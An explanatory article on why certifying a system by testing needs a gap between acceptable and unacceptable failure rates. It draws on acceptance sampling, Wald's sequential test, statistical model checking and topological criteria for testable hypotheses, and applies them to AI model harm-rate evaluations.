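# Why certification requires a gap between acceptable and unacceptable systems

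## What a test is asked to promise

Certification by testing means declaring a whole system fit for use after observing only some of what it does. Factory inspectors certify batches of goods from a handful of items, and developers and regulators now judge AI models from a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Statisticians and theoretical computer scientists have both studied what such a verdict can guarantee, and both found that there must be a gap between the systems a test must pass and those it must fail, a range of systems for which either verdict is acceptable. The gap lets a tester keep the chance of a wrong verdict low for every system, which is impossible without it. Its width largely determines how many observations the test needs and how much a pass guarantees.

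Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to an unknown share p of user requests, and a safety rule limits p to 1%. A tester sees n answers, marks each one harmful or harmless, and must then pass or fail the model.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on how the tester elicits answers and on the scoring rule, as well as on the model. A stricter judge produces a higher rate from the same model. In the example, p is therefore the failure rate on one fixed stream of requests under one fixed scoring rule. The example also assumes that the tester draws requests from that stream independently at random and scores every answer correctly. Real evaluations rarely meet these conditions, but the difficulty appears even when they hold.

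### Terms

The *boundary* is the limit set by the rule, here p = 1%. The *acceptable set* contains the systems that the test must pass with high probability, and the *unacceptable set* contains those that it must fail with high probability. The obvious choice is to put every system at or below 1% in the acceptable set and every system above 1% in the unacceptable set, which leaves no gap between the two sets.

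The alternative is to pick two numbers, the highest acceptable failure rate p0 and a larger p1, the lowest unacceptable one. They could be 0.5% and 1.5%, for example. Models with failure rates between p0 and p1 count as neither acceptable nor unacceptable and make up the *gap*. Its width, δ = p1 − p0, is the *margin*, which is one percentage point here. A model that fails on 1.2% of requests breaks the rule, but this test doesn't guarantee either that it will pass or that it will fail.

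A test can go wrong in two ways. *False certification* is passing an unacceptable system, and *false rejection* is failing an acceptable one. Keeping an error low means keeping its probability below some agreed figure, often 5%, for every system in the relevant set. Keeping only the average across systems below that figure would be easier, but the tester does not know which system is being tested, and the probability of error for that system could be well above the average.

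An observation is either a *sample*, the answer to a request drawn at random from the stream, or a *query*, the answer to a request the tester chose. *On Sample-Based Testers* (Goldreich and Ron, 2015) makes this distinction in property testing, the branch of computer science that studies how to decide whether a large object has some property by inspecting only a few parts of it. A standard tester there may query any part of the object, whereas a sample-based tester sees only independently drawn parts. If the model fails only on requests in one rare language, a tester who suspects this can check with a few queries, but random sampling may miss the fault for a long time. A test's *sample complexity* is the number of samples it needs, and its *query complexity* is the number of queries. The example uses samples throughout.

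The last term, *total variation distance*, measures how different two systems look to the tester. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) explains that this distance caps the chance of telling the two distributions apart. For example, if one model has p = 0.9% and another has p = 1.1%, the distance between them is 0.2 percentage points for a single answer and 7.4 points for a record of 100 answers. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, the best possible guess after reading all 100 answers is right about 54% of the time.

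### Why both errors cannot be low when the sets touch

Those two models lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The first gets through 100 trials without a failure about 40% of the time, and the second about 33% of the time, so a run with no failures does little to distinguish them.

Suppose the tester passes a model only if all 100 answers are harmless. This rule rejects the 0.9% model, which is within the limit, six times in ten, and certifies the 1.1% model one time in three. Allowing one harmful answer lowers false rejection to 23% but raises false certification to 70%. The two error rates add up to about 93% under either rule. No other rule would do noticeably better, because the total variation distance sets a minimum for this sum.

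*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the general form of that floor. For any test and any pair of acceptable and unacceptable systems, the chance of rejecting the acceptable system plus the chance of certifying the unacceptable one is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the records that the two systems produce. A tester who ignores the data and tosses a coin has a one-half chance of each error, and these sum to 1. The distance is therefore the most that using the data can reduce this sum. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models.

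| Answers seen | Distance, 0.9% against 1.1% | Smallest possible sum of errors | Distance, 0.99% against 1.01% | Smallest possible sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 93% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 75% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% | 8% | 92% |

More answers make it easier to tell any given pair of models apart. But the models in the second pair are ten times closer together than those in the first, and telling them apart with 10,000 answers is about as hard as telling the first pair apart with 100. If the sets touch, there is always a closer pair, so however many answers the tester decides to collect, some acceptable model and some unacceptable model are so close that their records are practically indistinguishable.

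*If the acceptable set and the unacceptable set touch, then for every fixed number of observations, the worst-case chance of false rejection and the worst-case chance of false certification add up to at least 1.* No test can keep both below one half, let alone below 5%, because the chance of passing cannot jump as p crosses the boundary.

Larsson and colleagues qualify the converse, which says that some separation between the two sets is enough for a test to beat a coin flip. The separation must hold between mixtures of systems as well as between single systems (technically, between the convex hulls of the two sets, suitably closed). A test that works on every acceptable system also works on one drawn at random from any mixture of them, so mixtures of acceptable systems must look different from mixtures of unacceptable ones. This doesn't change the example, because under any sensible pass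 mark the hardest models to classify are the two at the edges of the gap, and mixing in easier ones cannot make the tester's task harder.

Engineers who check software and hardware by repeated simulation met the same obstacle. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys tests of whether a system satisfies a property with at least some threshold probability. It reports that a test with a single threshold cannot ensure low probabilities of both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a system. The remedy is the same gap, placed around the threshold and known in sequential statistics as an "indifference region". The tester declares in advance that a system inside the region may receive either verdict. A narrower region needs more simulation runs.

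### What remains possible

A maximum failure rate of 1% is a precise boundary, and every model is either over it or not. Someone who could read every answer a model will ever give could count the failures and tell which. Certification requires a gap because testers read only n of those answers.

It also doesn't stop a tester from telling apart systems that are far from the line. If p0 = 0.05% and p1 = 3%, passing only models with a clean record on 100 answers keeps both errors just under 5%. This short test is sound, and a model with three times the permitted failure rate will seldom pass it, but its gap is very wide. A test of 100 answers cannot support a certificate that reads "below 1%" and is also fair to developers whose models are slightly below 1%.

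A tester can also control just one of the two errors. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean record of 299 answers has less than a 5% chance of occurring. A tester who passes only such records will therefore certify a model above the limit less than 5% of the time, however slightly it exceeds the limit. But this test also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a failure rate of 0.9% passes about 7% of the time, one with a rate of 0.5% passes about 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. Kaur also uses the same reasoning to read a clean record as an upper bound, so that 520 answers without a harmful one support the statement, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.57%. This is useful information about the model, but it does not show whether the true rate is 0.5% or zero.

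Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, work through the parallel case of a coin. Let one hypothesis be that the chance of heads is at most one half and the other that it is more. The sets touch, and still a test exists that keeps the error under the first hypothesis below any chosen level and that is eventually right about every individual coin as the tosses accumulate. "Eventually" is the weak point, since no number of tosses fixed in advance is enough for all the coins on the other side. If the two sets lie a fixed distance apart on either side of one half, a single test brings both errors down together, at a rate that the tester can state beforehand. (A tester who may also answer "undecided" has further options.)

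The words "fixed budget" are important to the claim. Enough testing will eventually show which side of the boundary a particular model is on, unless it is exactly on the boundary. But a certifier has to announce the size of the test before knowing how close the model is to the boundary, and usually can't keep testing indefinitely.

### Where the boundary lies and how wide the gap is

People who argue about safety thresholds often confuse the decision of where to put the boundary with the decision of how wide a gap to leave around it.

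Where to set the threshold is a judgment about tolerable harm, which testing cannot supply. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a certification scheme on this point. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. Engineers start measuring only in the second stage. Levy and Perl compare the first stage with aviation, where regulators and engineers settled over decades on one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and with speed limits, where society accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility. They complain that the main AI regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, require acceptable risk without quantifying it.

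Setting a maximum acceptable failure rate does not determine how wide the gap between acceptable and unacceptable systems is. Levy and Perl's scheme certifies a system if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed that maximum. This guards against false certification, but the sample size, rather than the authority, determines how far below the maximum a system's failure rate must be for it to pass reliably.

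China sets a numerical pass mark in a national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It requires assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank and check the model's answers for 31 types of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all of them. A second check, by software, has the same pass mark. The standard sets no gap between passing and failing rates, and read literally it needs none, because it defines the rate as a proportion of the sampled content, which can be counted exactly. A gap appears when the result is used to judge the model itself. If the thousand answers behave like independent draws, a model with a true failure rate of 9.9% passes one such check about 57% of the time, and a model with 10.1% passes about 48% of the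 time. Models at 8.5% or below pass at least 95% of the time, and models at 12% or above fail at least 95% of the time. Limiting wrong verdicts to 5% therefore leaves a gap of roughly three and a half percentage points, which the standard does not mention.

Legay and Delahaye describe the same situation for data collected in advance. The tester can no longer narrow the region by adding runs, so testers usually set its width to zero and choose the pass mark so that a system exactly on the threshold has about an even chance of passing. This is a reasonable way to use the available data, but it guarantees little for systems near the threshold.

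The number of prompts a test needs depends separately on where the gap lies and how wide it is. Kaur compares an "elevated" harm rate with an "acceptable" one that is a fixed fraction of it, and calculates how long a clean record must be before it is ten times as likely under the acceptable rate as under the elevated one. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of half that, the answer is 458 prompts. If the rule lowers the elevated rate to 0.1% and keeps the ratio at one half, the answer rises to 4,602. If the elevated rate stays at 1% but the acceptable rate rises to 0.9%, Kaur's formula gives 2,281. The rule in this last case is no stricter than in the first, so the test is about five times as long only because the two rates are closer together.

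The position of the gap relative to the legal limit also determines who bears the risk. If p1 is the legal limit of 1% and p0 is below it, every model over the limit fails with high probability, but developers whose models fall between p0 and 1% may be denied a certificate they deserve. If p0 is the limit and p1 is above it, those developers will very probably get their certificates, but the public bears the risk that models somewhat over 1% are certified too. An authority that publishes only "1%" lets whoever designs the test choose between these options.

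## Factory inspection and sequential tests, 1929 to 1947

In the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had to divide this risk between the makers and users of telephone equipment. The equipment came in *lots*, batches of similar pieces, and inspecting every piece often cost too much or would have destroyed the whole lot. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out how to judge a lot from a sample, which statisticians call acceptance sampling. The inspector draws n pieces at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than a preset *acceptance number*, c. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece.

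### The consumer's risk and the producer's risk

Dodge and Romig start from a tolerance, the largest share of defective pieces that a satisfactory lot may contain. They treat it as the "border line of distinction" between satisfactory and unsatisfactory lots. They fix the chance of accepting a lot exactly at the tolerance and call it the *consumer's risk*. Worse lots are accepted less often, so the consumer's risk is an upper limit on the chance of accepting any of them. In the terms used for certifying AI models, the tolerance is p1 and the consumer's risk is the worst-case chance of false certification.

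Consumers would have preferred a different promise, that no more than a stated share of the lots they receive will be unsatisfactory. Dodge and Romig declined to make it because the actual share depends on how many bad lots the producer submits, which the inspector doesn't know and which may change. Suppose a plan accepts 96% of good lots and 10% of bad ones. If nine in ten submitted lots are bad, nearly half of the accepted lots will be bad, even though the plan has worked as designed. Likewise, a 5% chance of false certification does not mean that 95% of certified models are within the limit.

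Dodge and Romig's worked example has lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Many pairs of sample size n and acceptance number c meet these conditions. Dodge and Romig choose the pair that needs the least inspection when the factory's output is at its normal level of 1% defective, which is a sample of 130 with an acceptance number of 3. Some lots fail and need full inspection, so the inspector examines about 164 pieces per lot on average.

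If the draws are independent, the binomial distribution gives this plan a 96% chance of accepting a lot with a failure rate of 1%, 74% at 2%, 45% at 3%, 23% at 4% and just over 10% at 5%. Plotted against the failure rate, these probabilities form the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, or acceptance curve. It slopes down smoothly, with no break at the 5% border line. A lot with 4% defective pieces is satisfactory by definition, yet the plan rejects it more than three times in four. In practice the plan had a gap from about 1% to 5%, although only the upper end had a name.

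They could accept this because inspectors checked every piece in a rejected lot, removed the defective ones and sent the rest on to the customer. A false rejection therefore meant little more than extra labour. A tester of AI models has no equivalent way to salvage a wrongly rejected model.

The risk at the lower end got its name later. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, define the *producer's risk* as the chance that a plan fails to accept a lot when the factory is running at its usual quality, which is false rejection at p0. Acceptance sampling soon spread well beyond telephones. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to assure the quality of war material gave it "a large boost". Bell engineers helped write the plans that grew into the American military standard.

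Inspectors now usually state both an acceptable and a rejectable quality level from the start. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary risks as 5% for the producer at the acceptable level and 10% for the consumer at the rejectable one. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objects to fixing these risks without regard to lot size. The objection has some force, because wrongly judging a lot of a million pieces does more damage than wrongly judging a lot of a hundred, while the sample needed for given risks hardly changes. But even if the risks varied with lot size, inspectors would still need two separate quality levels.

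### Why the acceptance curve cannot jump

No inspection rule, even one more sophisticated than counting defects, gives a curve with a sharp drop at the boundary, and the proof is short.

Take any rule that turns n independent results into a verdict. It may look at the order of the failures, or toss a coin in doubtful cases. A system with failure rate p produces any particular record containing k failures with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiply this by the chance that the rule passes that record, and add up over all records. The system's chance of passing is then

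A(p) = a₀(1 − p)ⁿ + a₁p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙpⁿ,

where aₖ is the sum of the rule's pass chances over all the records with k failures. These coefficients depend on the rule alone. So A(p) is a polynomial in p, and polynomials are continuous: a small enough change in p makes an arbitrarily small change in A(p).

Now suppose the acceptable and unacceptable sets touch at a boundary p\*. The worst-case chance of false rejection is at least 1 − A(p) for every acceptable p. Acceptable rates come arbitrarily close to p\*, so by continuity this chance is at least 1 − A(p\*). The same argument for unacceptable rates shows that the worst-case chance of false certification is at least A(p\*). The two chances add up to at least 1, so by this measure no test does better than one that ignores the data.

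Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, makes the same point to people who plan tests of American military equipment. They often work with a single required level of performance and no margin, and Truett warns that the two risks then sum to 1. In one example, a system must succeed at least 90% of the time, and the budget allows 50 trials. If the test permits one failure, a system exactly at the limit has a 3.4% chance of being accepted, and if it permits two, the chance is 11%. But a system that fails only 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, is accepted just 28% of the time under the first rule and 54% under the second. Truett advises planners to ask, for every requirement, what level of performance should pass and what level should fail.

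### What a narrow gap costs

Separating p0 from p1 makes a test possible, but a short test still can't do much with a narrow separation. A simple bound shows this. For each trial, draw a random number between 0 and 1. Let the better system fail if the number is below p0, and the worse system if it is below p1. Each system then fails at its proper rate, and their results differ only when the number lands between p0 and p1, which has probability p1 − p0. Over n trials, the chance that the two records differ anywhere is at most n(p1 − p0). Identical records get identical treatment, so

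A(p0) − A(p1) ≤ n(p1 − p0).

To keep both error probabilities at 5%, a test needs enough trials that their number multiplied by the difference between the two rates is at least 0.9. A test of 1% against 2% therefore needs at least 90 trials, and a test of 1% against 1.01% needs at least 9,000.

The true requirement is much higher, because the bound leaves out most of the effect of chance. In n trials the number of failures averages np, and it typically strays from that average by about √(np(1 − p)). For large n its distribution is close to the normal curve. Suppose the tester passes systems with at most c failures. False rejection at p0 has probability α if c lies z_α standard deviations above the average for p0, where z_α is the corresponding point on the normal curve (1.645 for 5%). False certification at p1 has probability β if c lies z_β standard deviations below the average for p1:

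c = np0 + z_α√(np0(1 − p0)) and c = np1 − z_β√(np1(1 − p1)).

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n ≈ [(z_α√(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]².

With p0 = 1%, p1 = 2% and both errors at 5%, n is about 1,550. A model at the good rate produces 15 or 16 failures on average, one at the bad rate produces 31, and the pass mark is about 22. Lowering p1 to 1.1% raises n to 112,000, and lowering it to 1.01% raises n to 10.8 million. Once the two rates are close together, n is roughly proportional to 1/δ², where δ = p1 − p0 is the margin, so each tenfold narrowing of the gap multiplies n by roughly a hundred. This happens because the expected difference in failures grows in proportion to n while the random scatter grows only with √n, and the test needs enough trials for the difference to clearly exceed the scatter.

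For finite lots, narrowing the gap between the acceptable and rejectable levels can defeat the purpose of sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates that 51 pieces are enough for a lot of 500 with an acceptable level of 5% and a rejectable level of 15%. Lowering the rejectable level to 8% raises the sample to 226, nearly half the lot. A perfectly sharp acceptance curve requires inspecting all 500.

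The formulas also assume independent trials. Dodge and Romig asked for lots made under the same conditions, and BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* still assumes that defects "occur randomly and with statistical independence". If one fault causes many failures at once, as when a test set contains fifty paraphrases of the same request, 1,550 results provide less information than 1,550 independent trials would.

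### Wald's sequential test

A fixed sample wastes effort on easy cases. An inspector who finds ten defects in the first thirty pieces learns little useful from the next hundred. Dodge and Romig's *double sampling* takes a small first sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 pieces with a double plan that takes 88 pieces and, if needed, 88 more. The two plans have almost the same acceptance curve near the levels that matter, but at a 1% failure rate the double plan uses about 106 pieces on average. In 1929 Dodge and Romig judged that taking more than two samples was seldom worth interrupting the work.

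*Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, traces a line from double sampling through Walter Bartky's many-stage plans of 1943 to the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose wartime research took the idea to its limit by letting the tester decide after every observation. According to Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had met Wald's problem as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald published the theory in 1945 and in a book in 1947. His 1945 paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, lets the investigator choose the two risks of a wrong decision and ties each risk to a chosen value of the quantity under test, p0 or p1.

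The method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, keeps a running score of how much better the results so far fit p1 than p0. Take p0 = 1% and p1 = 2% again, with both error rates at 5%.

The score starts at zero. A harmful answer is twice as likely from the 2% model as from the 1% model, so it raises the score by ln(p1/p0) = ln 2, or 0.693. A harmless answer is slightly less likely from the 2% model, so it changes the score by ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), or −0.0102. After every answer, the tester compares the score with two limits. The model fails if the score has reached ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 19, or 2.944, and passes if it has fallen to ln(β/(1 − α)), here −2.944. Otherwise the tester draws another answer.

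With these numbers, a model passes after 291 harmless answers in a row. For each harmful answer it gives, it needs about 68 more harmless ones to pass. It fails as soon as it gives a fifth harmful answer within the first 56.

Any record that fails a model is at least 19 times as likely at p1 (2%) as at p0 (1%). Summed over all such records, this means a 1% model fails at most one-nineteenth as often as a 2% model, so it fails at most 5.3% of the time. The same argument at the lower limit shows that false certification happens at most 5.3% of the time. Legay and Delahaye repeat an example in which the target errors were 20% and 10%. Wald's limits guarantee errors of at most 22.2% and 12.5%, and in 10,000 simulated runs the actual errors were about 17.5% and 8.2%. Actual errors are usually below the targets because the score tends to overshoot the limit on its last step.

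The average length of the sequential test is the score's average final value divided by its average change per answer. At p = 1%, the average change is 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.01015, or about −0.0031. The score finishes at the lower limit 95% of the time and at the upper limit 5% of the time, so its average final value is −2.65, ignoring overshoot. The test therefore takes about 850 answers on average, compared with 1,550 for the fixed test. At p = 2%, the average is about 680.

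Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, whether the true rate is p0 or p1, this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates no higher. (*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) gives a new proof for one special case, such as a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time.) Their theorem does not cover the rates in between, where the test is slowest. If a model fails on about 1.4% of requests, the score has no clear trend, so the test takes about 1,230 answers on average, and an unlucky run can take more than the fixed test would. Such a model has roughly an even chance of passing.

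Wald's test also needs the gap. If the tester sets p0 equal to p1, both steps become ln 1, which is zero, so the score never moves and the test never ends. A narrow gap makes the steps small and the test long. A model at 1% needs about 56,000 answers on average when tested against 1.1%, and about 5.3 million when tested against 1.01%. Both figures are half what the fixed test requires, but the number of answers still grows with the inverse square of the margin.

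Each trial of an AI agent costs money, so halving the number of trials is worthwhile. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to check whether a new version of an agent performs worse than the old one, puts the cost of a trial between one cent and one dollar. At those prices, 850 trials cost between $8.50 and $850, and 5.3 million trials cost between $53,000 and $5.3 million.

Statisticians have since developed sequential tests that need no indifference region, including one in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014), but these tests have no fixed limit on the number of observations.

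### The indifference region in model checking

Computer scientists adopted these methods around 2002. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons proposed verifying systems too complicated to analyse exactly by simulating them many times. They marked each run as satisfying or violating the property being checked, and treated the runs as an inspector treats pieces from a lot. The user sets two limits on the probability of error.

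A specification of this kind contains a single threshold θ, for example "the system completes its task with probability at least 99%". As Legay and Delahaye explain, the tester replaces it with two values, θ − δ and θ + δ, and tests one against the other. Here δ is half the width of the gap, not the full width as in the formulas above. With θ = 99% and δ = 0.5 percentage points, the test compares failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, which takes about 1,000 runs in a fixed-length test if both error probabilities are 5%. Users of PRISM, a widely used model checker, enter the half-width, labelled "Indifference", and the two error probabilities.

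Centring the region on the threshold is a convention, and it determines who bears the risk even if no one has considered the question. A user who wants the threshold to be the lowest unacceptable rate has to shift the whole region to the safe side of the threshold.

Researchers also disagree about what the region means. Legay and Delahaye treat it as a preference, meaning that a system inside it is so close to θ that the user doesn't mind which verdict it gets. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, treat it as an assumption that the system's true probability lies outside the region by some known amount. The calculations are the same under both readings, but if the assumption is false, a verdict may be wrong with no stated limit on the probability of error, and nothing in the output shows this. The first reading suits certification better,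 because nobody knows in advance that a model's true probability is away from the boundary.

Gaps also accumulate when one test contains another. A specification might require that, with probability at least 90%, the system reaches a state from which it recovers with probability at least 99%. Checking a single run then requires an inner test, which makes errors of its own. Legay and Delahaye report that the tester has to trade the width of the inner test's gap against the width of the outer test's, and that in practice the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of tests.

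The method has changed little since. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) still describes Wald's test, with separate values for p0 and p1, as the field's traditional tool. In *SOCRATES*, Pham, Li and Sun (2020) offer statistical model checking as one way to verify neural networks, alongside a search for counterexamples.

### Does a rule of zero failures need a gap?

A regulator who cares only about safety may argue that no one needs to choose a p0, because the public is protected if a model passes only when it has no failures in the test.

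With a 1% limit on the failure rate, requiring 299 clean answers keeps the probability of false certification below 5%, as Kaur calculated. But the rule also rejects many acceptable models, because it has an acceptance curve like any other, and that curve determines a p0 even if the regulator doesn't choose one. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs (1 − p)²⁹⁹ ≥ 0.95, which means a failure rate of at most about 0.017%. The gap runs from 0.017% to 1%, so a developer who wants to be reasonably sure of a certificate has to meet a standard about 58 times stricter than the published one.

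In one example from Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables, the tolerance was 3%, the consumer's risk was 10%, and the factory normally ran at 0.45% defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed gave the required protection, but it failed 28.7% of lots of this normal quality. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gave the same protection and failed only 4.2%. The larger sample also required less inspection overall. Including the full inspection of failed lots, it averaged 205 pieces per lot, compared with 340 for the smaller sample.

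The same tradeoff applies at a 1% limit. Each rule in the table has at most a 5% chance of certifying a model exactly at that limit.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Failure rate that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.017% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.075% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.36% |
| 20 | 2,902 | 0.49% |

A zero-failure rule is efficient if acceptable systems practically never fail. When p0 is zero, a good system's results don't vary randomly, and the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to 1/δ. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% then increases the number of failure-free trials tenfold, to 2,995, rather than a hundredfold. Legay and Delahaye note that for a threshold of exactly zero, even Wald's test needs no fewer trials than a fixed plan.

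For systems that fail occasionally, the zero-failure rule shifts nearly all of the risk to the developer. A model that fails on 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, passes 22% of the time if the tester allows no failures in 299 trials and about 94% of the time if the tester allows up to 20 in 2,902. Both tests give the public the same protection, but the second requires 2,603 more trials.

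## Which boundaries can be tested at all, 1949 to 2026

The boundary on a failure rate is a single point. Certifiers may want to draw more complicated boundaries, such as one between models that treat two groups of users alike and models that do not. Statisticians looked for a general way to determine whether samples can distinguish one set of systems from another, and with what guarantee. They found that the answer depends on whether the two sets touch and, if so, which set contains the points where they touch.

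### From Berger and Wald to a coin with an irrational bias

Boeken and colleagues trace the search back to Berger and Wald, who worked out in 1949 when a test can hold both error probabilities to one half. Their result covers well-behaved families of distributions described by a few parameters. This threshold matters because a tester who can keep both error probabilities clearly below one half can make them as small as desired by splitting the sample into blocks, testing each block and taking a majority vote. If the test errs 40% of the time on one block, a vote over 101 blocks errs about 2% of the time.

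In 1960 LeCam and Schwartz gave a much more general condition, based on which systems count as close to one another. The condition is hard to check because it concerns records of every length at once, and they admitted that their notion of closeness was "not very easily accessible". Other statisticians solved particular problems. Ermakov (2014) later found that the conditions in several of their papers satisfied his own general ones, although they looked completely different.

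*On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable* (Cover, 1973) considers a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The tester must decide whether p is rational (a ratio of whole numbers) or irrational. Every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so no confidence interval around the observed share of heads ever rules out either answer.

Cover's test starts from a fixed list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1, with the simple ones first. At chosen times, the tester draws an interval around the observed share of heads and finds the first number on the list that falls inside it. If that number comes before a cut-off in the list, the tester concludes that p equals it, and otherwise that p is irrational. As the tosses accumulate, the interval shrinks and the cut-off moves down the list. If p is rational, the numbers listed before it eventually fall outside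 the interval, and the tester settles on p. If p is irrational, the first number inside the interval comes later and later in the list, and for nearly every such p it eventually stays past the cut-off.

Cover illustrates the idea with numbers that appear digit by digit. After five digits, the cut-off is place 59,049 on the list. The first number on the list that begins 0.14285 is 1/7, in 18th place, so the verdict is "rational". The first that begins 0.27182, the opening digits of e/10, is 109/401, in place 79,911. This is past the cut-off, so the verdict is "irrational".

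This procedure makes only finitely many mistakes with probability one, for every rational p and every irrational p outside a set of total length zero. But Cover warns that we will "never have the luxury of knowing" when the last mistake has happened. A physicist who keeps revising a theory may be able to accept that, but a certifier has to sign something on a particular day.

Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) simplified Cover's construction and extended it to some sets too large to list. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that definitions in this tradition are asymmetric, because they let the test fail on a small subclass of one of the two sets. Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, asked when a test makes only finitely many errors, with no exceptions in either set. Their answer requires the terms "open" and "closed".

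### Open and closed sets of coins

A set of coins is *open* if, for every coin in it, all coins with a sufficiently similar bias are also in it. The coins with p below 1/2 form an open set, because a small enough change to the bias of any such coin keeps it below 1/2. A set is *closed* if it contains every coin that its members come arbitrarily close to. The coins with p at most 1/2 form a closed set, and so does the single coin with p exactly 1/2. The set of coins with rational p is not open, because irrational biases lie arbitrarily close to every rational one, and not closed, because rational biases lie arbitrarily close to every irrational one.

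For systems with richer outputs than heads and tails, mathematicians mostly use the *weak topology*. Two systems are close if every bounded score that varies continuously with the output has nearly the same average for both. For coins, this means that the biases are close. A device that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 0.001 are close in the weak topology, which suits a tester whose instruments have limited precision. Their total variation distance is nevertheless 1, the largest possible, because a single perfectly accurate reading tells them apart.

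Dembo and Peres's criterion is that each of the two sets must be a countable union of closed sets. Whenever this holds, there is a test that errs only finitely often. Dembo and Peres proved the converse for distributions with sufficiently regular densities, and Boeken and colleagues removed that restriction by considering only tests that use finite-precision readings.

The converse has a short proof. Suppose some test is eventually right about every coin. For either hypothesis, let group m contain all the coins for which the chance that the test chooses the other hypothesis never exceeds one third from toss m onwards. That chance varies continuously with the coin's bias, so each group is closed, and together the groups make up the whole hypothesis. Each hypothesis must therefore be a countable union of closed sets. The rational numbers are such a union, because each single point is closed,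 but a classical theorem of topology shows that the irrational numbers are not. No test of rational against irrational biases can therefore be eventually right about every coin, so Cover's test had to have some exceptions.

### Verifiable, refutable and decidable

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, require more of a test than being right eventually. They call a hypothesis *verifiable* if, for any error limit the tester chooses, some method keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the hypothesis true within that limit and, if the hypothesis is true, becomes ever more certain to declare it true as data accumulate. A hypothesis is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. They borrow this pattern from computing, where someone watching an unknown program run can verify that it halts, by seeing it halt,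 but can never verify by watching that it will run forever.

Their main theorem says that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the weak topology. A set that is not open contains at least one system that has systems outside the set arbitrarily close to it. A method that usually declares the hypothesis true for that system will also do so for outside systems close enough to it, because the acceptance curve is continuous.

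If the set is open, there is a recipe. To verify that a coin has p above 1/2 with an error limit α, declare it after n tosses if the share of heads is at least

1/2 + √(ln(π²n²/6α) / 2n).

For α = 5%, the required share of heads is 59.3% after 1,000 tosses, 53.3% after 10,000 and 50.4% after a million. A coin with p at or below 1/2 has at most a 5% chance of ever meeting the requirement, even if the tester checks after every toss. A coin with p above 1/2 eventually meets it and keeps meeting it, but if p = 50.1%, the chance of meeting it reaches one half only after about 18 million tosses.

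The hypothesis that a coin's probability of heads, p, is exactly 1/2 is refutable but not verifiable. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, almost no hypothesis about the coin is decidable, because a decidable hypothesis must correspond to a set of coins that is both open and closed, and the only such sets are the empty set and the set of all coins.

### Five pairs of coin hypotheses

Boeken and colleagues use five pairs of hypotheses about a coin to classify the possible guarantees. A guarantee is *uniform* if one number of tosses, fixed in advance, is enough for every coin in the set.

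| First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | What a test can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| p is rational | p is irrational | Nothing for every coin: no test is even eventually right about all of them |
| p is rational | p is a rational number plus √2 | Eventually right about each coin, with no uniform control of either error |
| p ≤ 1/2 | p > 1/2 | Eventually right, with uniform control of the error under the first hypothesis |
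| p < 1/2 | p > 1/2 | Eventually right, with uniform control of wrong verdicts on both sides if the test may suspend judgement |
| p < 1/2 − ε | p > 1/2 + ε | Wrong verdicts and suspensions both vanish uniformly |

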